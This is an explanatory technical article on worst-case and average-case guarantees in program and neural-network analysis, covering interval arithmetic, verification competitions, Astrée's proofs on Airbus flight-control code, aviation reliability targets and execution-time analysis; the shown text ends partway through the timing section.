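# Worst-case and average-case guarantees in the analysis of programs and neural networks

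## Two questions about one program

Program analysis is the branch of computer science that works out what a program can do before anyone relies on it. It was developed for ordinary software, and in roughly the past decade researchers have extended its methods to neural networks. The methods can carry over because a trained network is also a program, although nobody wrote it line by line. It applies fixed arithmetic to turn one list of numbers into another.

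Anyone who wants to know whether such a program is safe can ask two different things. The worst-case question fixes a set X of allowed inputs and a property P, and asks whether

P(x) holds for every x in X.

One exception, a *counterexample*, is enough to make the answer no. The average-case question fixes an *input distribution* D, which assigns a probability to each possible input (for continuous inputs, to each region of them), and asks for

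Pr[P(x)] when x follows D, or the mean of an output f(x) when x follows D.

Take a network that approves or refuses loans. Whether it ever refuses an applicant who has no debts and a high income is a worst-case question. What share of this year's applicants it refuses is an average-case question, and the answer depends on who applies this year. An average-case answer always holds relative to some D, and a different D gives the same program a different failure rate. (The average running time of an algorithm, as textbooks treat it, is a different matter: it describes how the number of steps grows with the size of a random input.)

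Some properties can be stated only in the second, average-case form. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) gives the example of demographic parity, a fairness rule that requires the approval rate among disadvantaged applicants to be at least some fraction, commonly 0.8, of the rate among advantaged ones. Because the rule compares rates across groups, no single applicant can violate it.

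Where both forms make sense, an answer to one only partly settles the other. If P holds on all of X, the failure probability is zero for every D that stays inside X, but D may also produce inputs outside X. *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming* (2019) contrasts worst-case verification, which assumes a bounded disturbance, with probabilistic verification, which assumes a random disturbance that may be unbounded. Gaussian noise, for example, always has some chance of pushing an input out of X, where a worst-case proof no longer applies. In the other direction, a failure probability above zero means that a counterexample exists somewhere, but a probability of zero doesn't rule one out, because the program may still fail at a single point on a continuous range, which has probability zero.

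Mangal, Nori and Orso, in *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling*, argue for asking the average-case question of neural networks. Because training is itself random, a network can hardly be expected to behave correctly on its whole input space, and it might be reasonable to call it robust if it fails only on very unlikely inputs. On that view, a proof covering every input is unnecessary, and one counterexample doesn't show that the failure rate is high. The argument is good as long as inputs really do arrive at random, but it weakens when someone chooses them deliberately. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) notes that an adversary can usually change a network's answer on a correctly classified image with an alteration too small for a human to see. Such images may be extremely rare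 under D, but an adversary doesn't choose inputs by sampling from D.

### Soundness, completeness and false alarms

Nobody can run a program on every input, except in tiny cases, so an analysis has to use a substitute for the full set of behaviours. Cousot's *Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell* describes two. Testing examines a subset of the possible executions, so it can miss an error outside that subset. Abstract interpretation, a general theory of computable approximations to programs, uses a superset called an *over-approximation*, which contains every behaviour the program can show and perhaps some that it can't. If nothing in the superset reaches a forbidden state, the program can't reach one either. But the superset may include a forbidden state that the program never enters, in which case the analysis raises a *false alarm*.

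An analysis is *sound* if it never declares a false property true. It is *complete* if it always reaches a verdict, by a proof or a counterexample. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a tool that returns "unknown" for every property is sound. *Differentially Testing Soundness and Precision of Program Analyzers* (2018) notes that an imprecise analysis can produce false alarms and still be unsound.

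Research on program proofs and on neural networks uses "sound" and "complete" as mathematical logic does. A sound procedure declares nothing true that isn't, and a complete one declares true everything that is. Monniaux (2022) sets out this usage in *Completeness in Static Analysis by Abstract Interpretation, a Personal Point of View*. Coding guidance from the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University swaps the two terms, calling a tool "complete" if it misses no violations and "sound" if it raises no false alarms.

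For programs in general, no automatic method can be both sound and complete. Cousot traces this to undecidability. No program can answer every question about the possible executions of every program, so any sound automatic method raises false alarms on infinitely many correct programs. Designers mostly accept this from the start. Monniaux observes that they use interval arithmetic even though it obviously can't prove safety in general.

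Networks without loops are easier to verify because they perform a fixed number of operations. Boetius and colleagues describe complete procedures that check a property by splitting the inputs into smaller and smaller pieces until they can decide whether it holds on each one. A complete procedure is guaranteed to finish with an answer, but it may take a very long time. Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that no exact method had scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 activations, the values that a network's units compute.

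The scoring rules of the field's annual contest show how much it values soundness. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample, gets nothing for "unknown", and loses 150 for a wrong verdict, so one wrong verdict cancels fifteen correct ones. The true answer is generally unknown in advance, so when two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply the offending input, and the organizers run the network on it. There is no equally easy way to check a claim that the property holds.

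### A two-neuron example

A ReLU network alternates weighted sums with the function ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. Two such units are enough to show how an analysis loses information. Let x be uniform on [−1, 1] and let

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The second term is zero when x is positive, and the first term is zero when x is negative, so f(x) is the absolute value of x.

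Interval arithmetic replaces every number with a range and computes with the endpoints. The input x lies in [−1, 1], and so does −x, so each ReLU output lies in [0, 1] and their sum in [0, 2]. The true range is [0, 1]. The sum can't reach 2 because both terms would have to equal 1, which would require x to be both 1 and −1. The interval [0, 2] is enough to prove that f(x) never exceeds 3. It is too wide to prove that f(x) never exceeds 1.5, so the analysis raises a false alarm even though that property is true. Splitting the input range at zero fixes this. On [0, 1] the second term is exactly 0, so the sum lies in [0, 1], and the same argument, with the terms swapped, works on [−1, 0]. The splitting procedures mentioned above are based on this idea.

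Now the average case. Each of the two terms is zero half the time and uniform on [0, 1] the other half. Its mean is 1/4 and the mean of its square is 1/6, which makes its variance 1/6 − 1/16 = 5/48. For independent terms, variances add, and someone who treats the two as independent gets 10/48 for f, or about 0.21. But f is uniform on [0, 1], and its variance is 1/12, about 0.08. The missing piece is the covariance. The product of the two terms is always zero, so their covariance is 0 − (1/4)(1/4) = −1/16, and it enters the sum twice: 10/48 − 6/48 = 4/48 = 1/12. (The mean comes out right in any case, since means add whether or not the terms depend on each other.)

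Changing one sign gives a second function,

g(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x.

Interval arithmetic subtracts [0, 1] from [0, 1] and gets [−1, 1], which is exactly right this time. The independence assumption again gives a variance of 10/48, because squaring removes the minus sign. The covariance term now has the opposite sign, so the true variance is 10/48 + 6/48 = 1/3. The independence assumption therefore underestimates the variance of g by a factor of 1.6, whereas it overestimated the variance of f by a factor of 2.5.

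Safety questions tend to concern the tails of a distribution. Suppose an output above 0.9 counts as a failure. An analyst who has only a mean and a variance might fit a normal curve to them. The variance of 10/48 gives a standard deviation of about 0.456, so the threshold lies 0.88 standard deviations above f's mean of 1/2 and 1.97 above g's mean of 0.

| | f, the absolute value of x | g, equal to x |
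|---|---|---|
| True range | [0, 1] | [−1, 1] |
| Range from intervals | [0, 2] | [−1, 1] |
| True variance | 1/12 ≈ 0.083 | 1/3 ≈ 0.333 |
| Variance if the terms were independent | 10/48 ≈ 0.208 | 10/48 ≈ 0.208 |
| True probability of exceeding 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Estimate from the normal curve | about 0.19 | about 0.024 |

The estimate is nearly twice the true failure rate for f and about half the true rate for g. A little of this error comes from using a normal curve for a uniform variable. But with the correct variances, the same curve gives 0.083 and 0.060, so most of the error comes from the independence assumption.

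Both methods ignore the fact that the two terms come from the same x. The computed interval may be too wide, but it always contains the true range, however the terms depend on each other. The variance estimate can be too high or too low, and a reader can't tell which from the number 10/48 alone. Methods that carry covariances as well as means through a network try to keep the term that is lost by assuming independence.

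### What stands behind an answer

The toy example happens to pair the worst-case question with a proof and the average-case question with a guess. The choice of question is separate from the kind of support for the answer, though people often take "worst-case" to mean rigorous and "average-case" to mean approximate. Each question can be answered with any of three kinds of support: a proof, a *confidence bound* (a limit computed from random samples, which is wrong with at most a stated small probability) or a *heuristic estimate* (a best guess, with no guarantee for the case at hand).

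The tools in the annual competition look for a proof about every input. A typical task starts from one image and a small radius ε, and the tool has to prove that the correct label keeps the highest score for every image whose pixel values all differ from the original by at most ε. Such a proof covers the mathematics of the network and depends on the software that produced it. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) report in *SoundnessBench* that the verifier Marabou claimed success on 100% of a set of vision transformer tasks in the 2023 contest, but the result later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver. A proof also may not hold for the network as it actually runs, because many verification algorithms reason about exact real numbers while the network uses finite-precision arithmetic. Ladner and colleagues concede that a counterexample very close to the boundary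 may count as valid or invalid depending on numerical details of the execution.

Some methods answer the same worst-case question without proof. An adversarial attack searches for a bad input, usually by following the network's gradients toward lower scores for the correct label. If the search succeeds, the input it finds is a counterexample. If it fails, the most one can say, in the words of Cohen and colleagues, is that "a specific attack was unable to find any". Zhou and colleagues showed that a failed search can miss counterexamples that exist. They trained 26 networks to misclassify certain inputs chosen in advance, by a narrow margin, and to resist attack nearly everywhere else. After they removed every planted input that a stronger attack could still find, 206 counterexamples remained. They built these networks for the purpose, so the result doesn't measure how often attacks fail on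 ordinary ones. The remaining counterexamples can be used to test verifiers, because any tool that reports a proof on one of these tasks must be wrong. The test exposed bugs in Marabou, NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN, the last of which went on to win the 2026 competition.

A worst-case claim can come with a confidence bound. Cohen and colleagues take an image classifier and build a new one from it, which returns whichever label the original gives most often when Gaussian noise is added to the picture. They prove that if one label wins often enough under noise, no change to the picture within a certain radius can alter the new classifier's answer. The theorem covers every such change, but it depends on a probability that nobody can compute exactly for a neural network. They estimate that probability from 100,000 noisy copies of the picture, which leaves at most a 0.1% chance that the stated radius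 is wrong.

*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) also uses samples to support a claim about any input in a region, at a stated confidence level. It estimates the smallest and largest values inside the network using statistical tolerance limits, which call for more caution. A tolerance limit, in its usual sense, covers a stated share of a population, so a rare input can lie outside it. Cohen and colleagues avoid this problem because their theorem lets them derive a claim about every perturbation from a probability.

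Proofs about probabilities are less familiar than proofs about all inputs, but the method is simple. Boetius and colleagues cut the input space into boxes. For each box, bounds on the network's output show that the property holds throughout, show that it fails throughout, or leave it undecided. Adding up the probabilities of the decided boxes gives lower and upper limits on the probability that the property holds, and cutting the boxes further brings these limits closer together. For the function f above, we can cut [−1, 1] into 32 equal pieces, each with probability 1/32. Interval arithmetic proves that f exceeds 0.9 on the two outermost pieces and stays below 0.9 on all the others except the two next to them, which remain undecided. The failure probability is therefore between 2/32 and 4/32, or 0.0625 and 0.125. These limits contain the true value of 0.10 and rule out the kind of error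 that produced 0.19.

On real networks the procedure takes more computation but works the same way. For one network in an aircraft collision-avoidance system, with inputs distributed uniformly over the region in question, Boetius and colleagues proved within an hour that between 1.12% and 1.75% of the inputs violate a given property. Another tool took almost nine hours to compute the exact figure, 1.43%. A third tool, which uses sampling, took 65 seconds to give an upper bound of 3.61% at 99.9% confidence. All three results are average-case answers to the same question.

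Proving limits of this kind requires the exact probability of each box, which is easy to compute for some distributions and hard for others. *BaB-prob* (2025), a verifier for statements about networks under Gaussian noise, faces this difficulty in its experiments, where the probabilities can take a long time to compute analytically when the noise has many dimensions. Boetius and colleagues also do not account for rounding errors in the probability calculation, though they expect that their approach could.

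The heuristic estimate of an average has already appeared, as the 0.19 and the 0.024 in the table. That leaves the most common combination of all, a confidence bound on a failure rate. *Monte Carlo sampling* runs the program on inputs drawn at random from D and counts. The observed share of failures is only an estimate until someone attaches a statement about how far off it can be, and for the case that testers hope for, in which nothing goes wrong, that statement has a very simple form. If the true failure probability is p, then N independent runs all come out clean with probability (1 − p)^N. Values of p for which this drops below 5% are hard to reconcile with a clean record. The borderline value solves (1 − p)^N = 0.05, so N ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p,

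p ≈ 3/N.

If a program completes N random runs without failing, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure probability is at most about 3/N. For 300 runs, the rule gives 1%, and the exact expression, 1 − 0.05^(1/N), gives 0.99%. Cohen and colleagues use the same expression with 0.001 in place of 0.05, which raises the approximate bound to 6.9/N. Testers can apply the rule without knowing how the program works or how large it is, but the runs must be independent and follow D, and the testers must be able to recognize a failure.

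To support a claim of at most one failure in a million runs, a tester needs about three million clean runs. With only ten thousand runs, a program that fails once in a million will almost certainly pass them all, but the bound will be 3 in 10,000, about 300 times the true rate. Mangal and colleagues warn that rare violations may require a prohibitive number of samples, and they propose analysing the network's structure to reduce that number.

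## Airliner flight-control code: proving that no run-time error can occur

In a fly-by-wire airliner, a computer sits between the pilot's controls and the surfaces that steer the aircraft. Throughout the flight, its program repeats a loop in which it reads the sensors, computes commands, sends them out and waits for the next clock tick. The program might divide by zero, compute a number too large for its memory cell, or read past the end of a table. Programmers call these *run-time errors*, and after most of them the C language no longer defines what the program does. A proof that they cannot occur is a worst-case guarantee, because it must cover every allowed sequence of sensor readings.

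Airbus has used Astrée to check whether flight-control code can produce a run-time error. Astrée is a static analyser, a tool that examines a program's text without running it, and researchers in Paris started building it in November 2001. Two years later, according to the École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, Astrée automatically proved that the Airbus A340's primary flight-control software, which has 132,000 lines of C, is free of run-time errors. The proof took 1 hour and 20 minutes on a PC.

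### A loop in the interval domain

Astrée uses abstract interpretation, the method of supersets introduced above. A *concrete state* of a program consists of a position in the code and the value of every variable. The analyser works with descriptions of sets of these states, and an *abstract domain* determines which descriptions are available. The simplest is the interval domain, where a description consists of one range per variable.

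Take a short loop that clears an array t, whose 100 cells have the numbers 0 to 99:

```
i = 0;
while (i < 100) {
    t[i] = 0;
    i = i + 1;
}
```

The analyser has to show that i lies in [0, 99] whenever the program writes to t[i]. Each kind of statement has a rule, called a *transfer function*, that turns the range before the statement into the range after it. The rule for i = i + 1 adds one to both ends, and the rule for the test i < 100 discards everything above 99. Where two paths through the program meet, the analyser takes the *join* of their ranges, which is the smallest interval that contains both. Here the paths meet at the top of the loop, which the program reaches once from the code before it and then again after each iteration.

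On the first arrival the range is [0, 0]. One round turns it into [1, 1], and joining the two ranges gives [0, 1]. Further rounds would give [0, 2], [0, 3] and so on. The range would stop growing after a hundred rounds, but the main loop of a flight-control program runs millions of times, and some ranges never stop changing. The analyser therefore extrapolates by *widening*. It compares two successive ranges and, if an end has moved, extends that end to infinity. Here the lower end stayed at 0 and the upper end moved, so the new candidate is [0, ∞).

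One more round checks the candidate. The test cuts [0, ∞) down to [0, 99], the addition gives [1, 100], and the join with the initial [0, 0] gives [0, 100]. This lies inside [0, ∞), so the candidate holds: the loop starts inside the range, and any round that begins inside it also ends inside it. The analyser can then replace [0, ∞) with the tighter [0, 100], a step called *narrowing*. After the test i lies in [0, 99], and every write stays inside the array. (Verifiers for neural networks pass ranges forward in much the same way, but a network without loops needs no widening.)

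Widening a bound straight to infinity often loses too much precision. One of the École's example programs repeatedly updates a variable by X = 0.9X + 35. No test in the program limits X, so if widening pushes its upper bound to infinity, the bound stays there, and the analyser warns of an overflow that can't happen. *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (Blanchet, Mauborgne and colleagues, 2003) describes how Astrée avoids this by raising the bound through a series of preset values. If 1,000 is one of them, it holds as a bound, because 0.9 × 1,000 + 35 is 935, which is below 1,000. Any preset value of 350 or more would also work.

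### Relations between variables

Suppose the loop has a second counter, j, which also starts at 0 and grows by one each round, and the program writes to t[j] instead of t[i]. The program is still correct, since j always equals i. But no test involves j, so after widening pushes its range to [0, ∞), nothing narrows it again, and the analyser reports that t[j] may fall outside the array. A better widening cannot remove this false alarm, because a list of separate ranges cannot express that j equals i.

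The *octagon* domain can express it by adding constraints of the form ±x ± y ≤ c, where x and y are variables and c is a constant. (In the plane, such constraints enclose a shape with at most eight sides.) The useful ones for this loop are i − j ≤ 0 and j − i ≤ 0. Both hold at the start, and adding one to each counter leaves the difference unchanged, so neither the join nor widening loosens them. Inside the loop, i is at most 99 and j − i is at most 0, so j ≤ 99 and the analysis no longer raises the alarm.

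The running time of octagon analysis grows with the cube of the number of variables, and the 132,000-line program that Blanchet and colleagues analysed has about 10,000 global variables. They therefore applied octagons only to small packs of variables that occur together in the code. Astrée found 2,600 such packs, with four variables each on average, but only 400 of them improved the result. Reusing the list of useful packs in later runs cut the analysis from 1 hour 40 minutes to 40 minutes.

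In *Astrée*, the Airbus engineers Delmas and Souyris describe a false alarm in a program that reformats data on board. The program picks a block of entries from a table by its starting position, which is at most 1,117, and its length, which is at most 342. Taken separately, these ranges allow a read at position 1,458, although the meaningful entries end at 1,118. The program never reads that far, because the long blocks start early. The engineers set Astrée to analyse each block separately at that point in the program, and the octagon domain then found a tight enough limit on the sum of start and length. Even so, the alarm disappeared only after Astrée's developers improved how the octagon and interval domains exchange information.

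Digital filters, which are everywhere in control software, defeat both domains. A filter in one of the École's examples computes each output as 1.5 times the last output, minus 0.7 times the one before, plus some terms that depend on the input. If all that is known is that both earlier outputs lie in [−M, M], the new one may be as large as 2.2M plus the input terms, so no finite M passes the check. Yet the filter is stable. Blanchet and colleagues write such a step as X′ = aX − bY + t, where X and Y are the last two outputs and |t| is at most T. They show that if 0 < b < 1 and a² < 4b, one step maps the ellipse

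X² − aXY + bY² ≤ k

into the ellipse of the same form with (√(bk) + T)² in place of k. The square root of k shrinks by the factor √b and grows by at most T, so the outputs never leave the ellipse once √k is at least T/(1 − √b). With a = 1.5 and b = 0.7, the condition a² < 4b reads 2.25 < 2.8, and it holds. For the whole example program, Astrée proves that the output stays within ±1327.05.

### Rice's theorem and the hunt for false alarms

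Each of these domains removes some false alarms, but no collection of them can remove all false alarms for every program, because of the undecidability mentioned earlier. The general result is Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. If a property concerns what programs compute, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no algorithm can decide for every program whether the program has that property.

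No analyser can always stop and correctly report whether a program can have a run-time error. Any program can be changed so that its own errors are harmless and it divides by zero after its last line. The changed program fails exactly when the original finishes. Such an analyser would therefore determine whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that. So a sound analyser that always stops must raise a false alarm on some program that runs forever and never reaches the division.

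The theorem concerns all programs at once, so it does not rule out a precise analysis of a limited set. Blanchet and colleagues point out that for any finite class of programs there is, in theory, an abstract domain that gives no false alarms, though someone still has to find it. Astrée's developers aimed at one family, control programs without recursion or dynamic memory allocation. A tool generates most of the code in these programs from engineers' block diagrams. The developers wanted almost no false alarms because, by their estimate, checking the alarms by hand at a false-alarm rate of 5% would take several person-years for a few hundred thousand lines.

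The developers started with an analyser that raised 1,200 false alarms on the 132,000-line program. They refined it on a program that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so they could presume that every alarm was false. They traced alarms to where the analysis had lost information, then made a transfer function more precise, changed the widening or designed a new domain. One such change often removed dozens or hundreds of alarms. By mid-2003 only 11 remained, or 3 on some versions of the program, and the developers completed the A340 proof, with no alarms, that November.

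The tool's inventors did that work. Delmas and Souyris describe how engineers at Airbus used Astrée on another control program, of about 200,000 lines, where each analysis took six hours. The first run gave 467 alarms. Many came from one small routine for which Astrée computed an output range hundreds of times wider than the input range, because it widened too often. The tool's developers supplied an option to widen half as often, which left 327 alarms. Most of those came from a function that interpolates in a table and divides by the difference between two neighbouring entries. Neighbouring entries always differ, but Astrée had only a range for the position in the table, so it couldn't rule out that the two entries were the same, and it computed a divisor between 0 and 45. Analysing each position separately, much like splitting the input range of the two-neuron function at zero, left 11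 alarms.

At least two of the 11 alarms were genuine. For one, the program checks that two hardware registers each hold at least 25, then reads them again to divide by their sum. A register can change between the two reads, so the sum can be zero. Souyris and Delmas's *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software* describes the other, where the program stores a constant in a variable too small for it and the result depends on the compiler. The engineers had to investigate every alarm, even the unlikely ones, because Astrée continues after an alarm only with the executions that avoid the error. If X may be zero, the first 1/X in the program raises an alarm, but a second 1/X right after it does not. A user who was not an expert in the theory eventually reduced the number of alarms to zero.

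The method has also worked on larger programs. Monniaux's *The parallel implementation of the Astrée static analyzer* reports that analyzing a fly-by-wire program of 380,000 lines took 10 hours 30 minutes and produced no false alarm, and *Static Analysis of Run-Time Errors in Embedded Real-Time Parallel C Programs* (2012) mentions Airbus control software of up to a million lines. AbsInt, which has sold Astrée since December 2009, states on an undated product page that Airbus France has used the tool since 2003 to develop safety-critical software for several aircraft series, including the A380.

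### What the proof leaves out

The proof covers overflow, division by zero, out-of-range table access and the other operations that the C standard leaves undefined, as well as any extra rules the user writes. Souyris and Delmas remark that it is "obviously not a proof that this program is safe". For example, a control law with a wrong sign would steer the aircraft the wrong way without causing a run-time error, and Astrée would raise no alarm.

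The proof also depends on facts that people supply and Astrée takes as given. The engineers declare a range for every sensor input. They replace the sine function with a stand-in that may return anything between −1 and 1, and they rewrite some assembly routines in C or remove them. They also cap the main loop at 3.6 million ticks, which is ten hours at one tick every 10 milliseconds, because some counters would eventually overflow if the program ran forever. If a sensor delivers a value outside its declared range, the proof no longer applies.

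On 4 June 1996, a wrong assumption about the range of a number caused the first Ariane 5 rocket to veer off course, break up and explode less than a minute after launch. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the trouble began in the unit that measures the rocket's attitude and movements, whose software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. One instruction converted a 64-bit number called the horizontal bias into a 16-bit integer, which can't hold anything above 32,767. The bias depends on horizontal velocity, and Ariane 5 moves sideways considerably faster than Ariane 4 early in its flight, so the number didn't fit. The unit shut down, as its specification required. The main computer then interpreted the unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits. A backup unit running the same software had shut down a moment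 earlier for the same reason.

Engineers had examined this instruction and found seven variables whose conversion could overflow. They protected four. They left the other three unprotected, partly to limit the computer's workload, and reasoned that physical limits or a wide margin would keep those values in range. The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification. The calculation was needed only to align the unit before lift-off, but it kept running for some 40 seconds of flight because of an Ariane 4 requirement.

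A sound analyser would have raised an alarm about this overflow if it had been given Ariane 5's velocities as the declared range, or no declared range at all. Given Ariane 4's velocities, it could have proved that the conversion never overflows, and the proof would have been correct for Ariane 4. Statistical evidence has the same weakness. Every successful Ariane 4 flight ran this code without failure, but on inputs from a different distribution from Ariane 5's.

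### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation's safety target is an average-case statement. Any one failure condition that could destroy an airliner should occur less than about once in 10⁹ flight hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that all of an aircraft's systems together should cause less than one accident in 10⁷ hours, and that this limit is divided among the perhaps 100 failure conditions that could cause one in a large aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

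Suppose a tester wants to show by random testing that flight-control software meets the target. By the 3/N rule, a 95% confidence bound of 10⁻⁹ per hour takes

N = 3/10⁻⁹ = 3 × 10⁹ hours

without a single failure, and at about 8,770 hours to the year that comes to some 340,000 years. Service records don't get there either. The fleet in Littlewood and Strigini's example flies about 10⁸ hours in its whole life. A spotless record over all that time would give a bound of 3 × 10⁻⁸, thirty times too high, and by then the aircraft would be due for retirement.

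In 1993 the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli did a similar calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* for a stricter target, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission. A program that just meets this target fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours, so a tester would wait more than a million years to see one failure. Running ten thousand copies in parallel would cut the wait to 114 years.

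They then considered two possible shortcuts. One is to fit a curve to a program's failure rate as programmers remove its bugs, then extrapolate. For a program from an earlier experiment, the fitted curve reached the target after 23 bugs had been removed, but the last of these would take about 340,000 years to appear (the match with the figure above is a coincidence). Littlewood and Strigini explain that debugging slows down because the bugs that cause frequent failures turn up first. The remaining bugs are harder to find, and removing them improves reliability less. In their data from a command and control system, the testing time needed to reach a given mean time between failures rose from 22 times that mean after 40 failures to 70 times after 130.

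The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and take a majority vote on their outputs. Suppose each version fails on one run in a million. If the failures are independent, two versions fail on the same run about three times in 10¹² runs, and at one run per second the system fails with a probability of about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence the probability could be anything from 0 to about 10⁻². The difference is a covariance, the same kind of term that was omitted in the two-neuron example. They cite an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence predicts. Nobody can test whether the versions are independent enough, because shared failures would have to be as rare as the target requires system failures to be.

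Certification authorities accept evidence about the development process instead. Souyris and Delmas write that avionics software counts as good if its developers followed DO-178B, the industry's software standard, since the methods for assessing hardware don't carry over. The standard calls for traceable requirements, reviews and tests, and for more of them when an error would have worse consequences. At its strictest level, tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. The standard gives no guidance on predicting failure rates. Its reason, quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, is that "currently available methods did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Proofs can be part of the evidence. Miné and Delmas report that certification authorities recognise sound static analysis as a reliable method.

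None of this evidence gives a probability of failure. Littlewood and Strigini quote the 10⁻⁹ requirement with the words "excluding software faults". The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the current American guidance, likewise separates the calculation of an average probability per flight hour from development assurance, the name for this kind of process evidence. Compliance with the strictest level doesn't establish that software fails less than once in 10⁹ hours, though the software may well be that reliable.

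The two 1993 papers disagree about how much this matters. Littlewood and Strigini think it unreasonable to exempt software from numerical targets when everything else on the aircraft has them, but conclude that there is no way to show that complex software meets such targets. Butler and Finelli doubt that software should be judged statistically, and hold that at this level of reliability the choice between formal proof and redundant versions has to rest on extrapolation or on reasoning other than experiment. For run-time errors, a proof gives a better figure than any test could, a probability of zero as long as the inputs stay within their declared ranges. Nobody has a comparable figure for the chance that a declared range or the control law is wrong. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) observes that expensive analyses claiming that accidents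 are as improbable as regulators require still often turn out to be wrong.

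## Execution time: a hard limit or a probability of exceeding one

A program without run-time errors can still fail by finishing late. A flight-control loop, for example, has to finish each round before the next clock tick, which may come every 10 milliseconds. Engineers call a program with such a deadline a *real-time task*. They want to know its *worst-case execution time*, the longest any run can take over all allowed inputs and initial hardware states. In an average-case analysis, they ask how likely a run is to exceed a given time.

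The simplest way to estimate a task's worst-case execution time is to run it on many test cases and note the longest time. *The Worst-Case Execution-Time Problem* (Wilhelm, Mitra and colleagues, 2008) reports that most of industry did this. Engineers often add a safety margin, and *A Survey of Probabilistic Timing Analysis Techniques for Real-Time Systems* (Davis and Cucu-Grosjean, 2019) gives 20% as an example, but nothing guarantees that the margin is enough. A single run with the worst input and the worst starting state would give the worst-case time, but in general nobody knows what they are.

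### Finding the costliest path

To compute an upper limit, a static analyser reads the machine code and builds a *control-flow graph*. The nodes are blocks of instructions that always run from start to finish, and the edges are the possible jumps between them. Every run is a path through this graph, but the graph also contains paths that no run can take. The tool needs a maximum number of passes for each loop, because otherwise the longest path would be infinite. It can often find this number by interval analysis of the kind Astrée uses. If that fails, an engineer has to supply it.

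Next the tool works out how long each block can take. For an old, simple processor, the manual gives a time for each instruction. A modern processor has a *cache*, a small, fast memory for recently used data, and a *pipeline*, which works on several instructions at once, so an instruction's time depends on what ran before it. The tool therefore computes which data are certain to be in the cache at each point of the program, whichever path led there, and treats every other access as a possible miss. It tracks the pipeline's possible states in the same way.

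When the analysis can't determine whether an access will miss the cache, assuming a miss is unsafe on some processors. Wilhelm and colleagues describe the Motorola ColdFire 5307, on which a cache hit can make the whole task slower than a miss would. After the hit, the processor fetches instructions from a branch that it turns out not to take, and these push useful data out of the cache. On processors with such *timing anomalies*, the tool may have to follow both possibilities.

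The last step combines the blocks. If block i takes at most tᵢ cycles (ticks of the processor's clock) and runs xᵢ times, the tool looks for the whole numbers xᵢ that maximize

t₁x₁ + t₂x₂ + … + tₙxₙ,

subject to linear constraints. The program starts once, control leaves each block as often as it enters it, and no loop exceeds its maximum number of passes. This is an *integer linear programme*. A solver has to find the true maximum, because a solution that is merely good would give a limit that is too low.

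For example, a loop might make 100 passes, each of which runs either a fast block of 10 cycles or a slow block of 1,000. The tool maximizes 10·x_fast + 1,000·x_slow subject to x_fast + x_slow = 100, and gets 100,000 cycles, with every pass slow. If an engineer knows that the slow block can run only on the first pass, perhaps because it loads a table that later passes reuse, they can add the constraint x_slow ≤ 1, which lowers the limit to 99 × 10 + 1,000 = 1,990 cycles. If the engineer is mistaken, the new limit is wrong, just as a wrong sensor range would invalidate one of Astrée's proofs.

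### Static limits against measured times

Since the exact worst case is usually unknown, researchers compare static limits with the longest times they have measured. Wilhelm and colleagues collected three such comparisons. In 1995 the limits were 20–30% above the measured times, on a processor where a cache miss took 4 cycles. In 2002 the gap was 15%, with a miss taking about 25 cycles, and in 2005 it was 30–50%, with misses taking between 60 and 200 cycles. The analysis improved over that decade, but the time penalty for each access it couldn't resolve grew much larger. On processors without a cache, student projects on industrial code mostly found gaps of 5–15%.

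If the tool's model of the processor is correct, the true worst case lies between the longest measured time and the static limit, so the real overestimate may be smaller than these percentages. Wilhelm and colleagues warn that manufacturers generally don't publish enough detail for anyone to check such a model, and that comparing it with measurements can reveal errors but can't rule them out. Aircraft makers nevertheless used static timing tools for the A380's fly-by-wire system. An analysis took from a few minutes for a task on a simple microprocessor to about a day for complex software on a complex one.

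### The same mean with two different tails

If the loop's slow block runs with probability 0.001 on each pass, a pass takes 10 cycles with probability 0.999 and 1,000 cycles otherwise. The average is then 10.99 cycles per pass and 1,099 for the loop. The hard limit is still 100,000 cycles, about 91 times the mean. A designer who reserves that much time will leave the processor idle for nearly all of it, and may prefer to reserve less and accept a small risk. That risk depends on how the passes are related.

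If the passes are independent, all 100 are slow with probability 0.001¹⁰⁰ = 10⁻³⁰⁰. If a single flag decides all of them, for instance because it selects a slower memory for the whole run, they are all slow with probability 0.001. As in the two-neuron example, the dependence leaves the mean unchanged, at 1,099 cycles. With K slow passes the loop takes 1,000 + 990K cycles, and the binomial distribution gives the probabilities for the independent case:

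| Time reserved (cycles) | Probability of exceeding it, independent passes | Probability of exceeding it, one shared flag |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.095 | 0.001 |
| 3,000 | 0.00015 | 0.001 |
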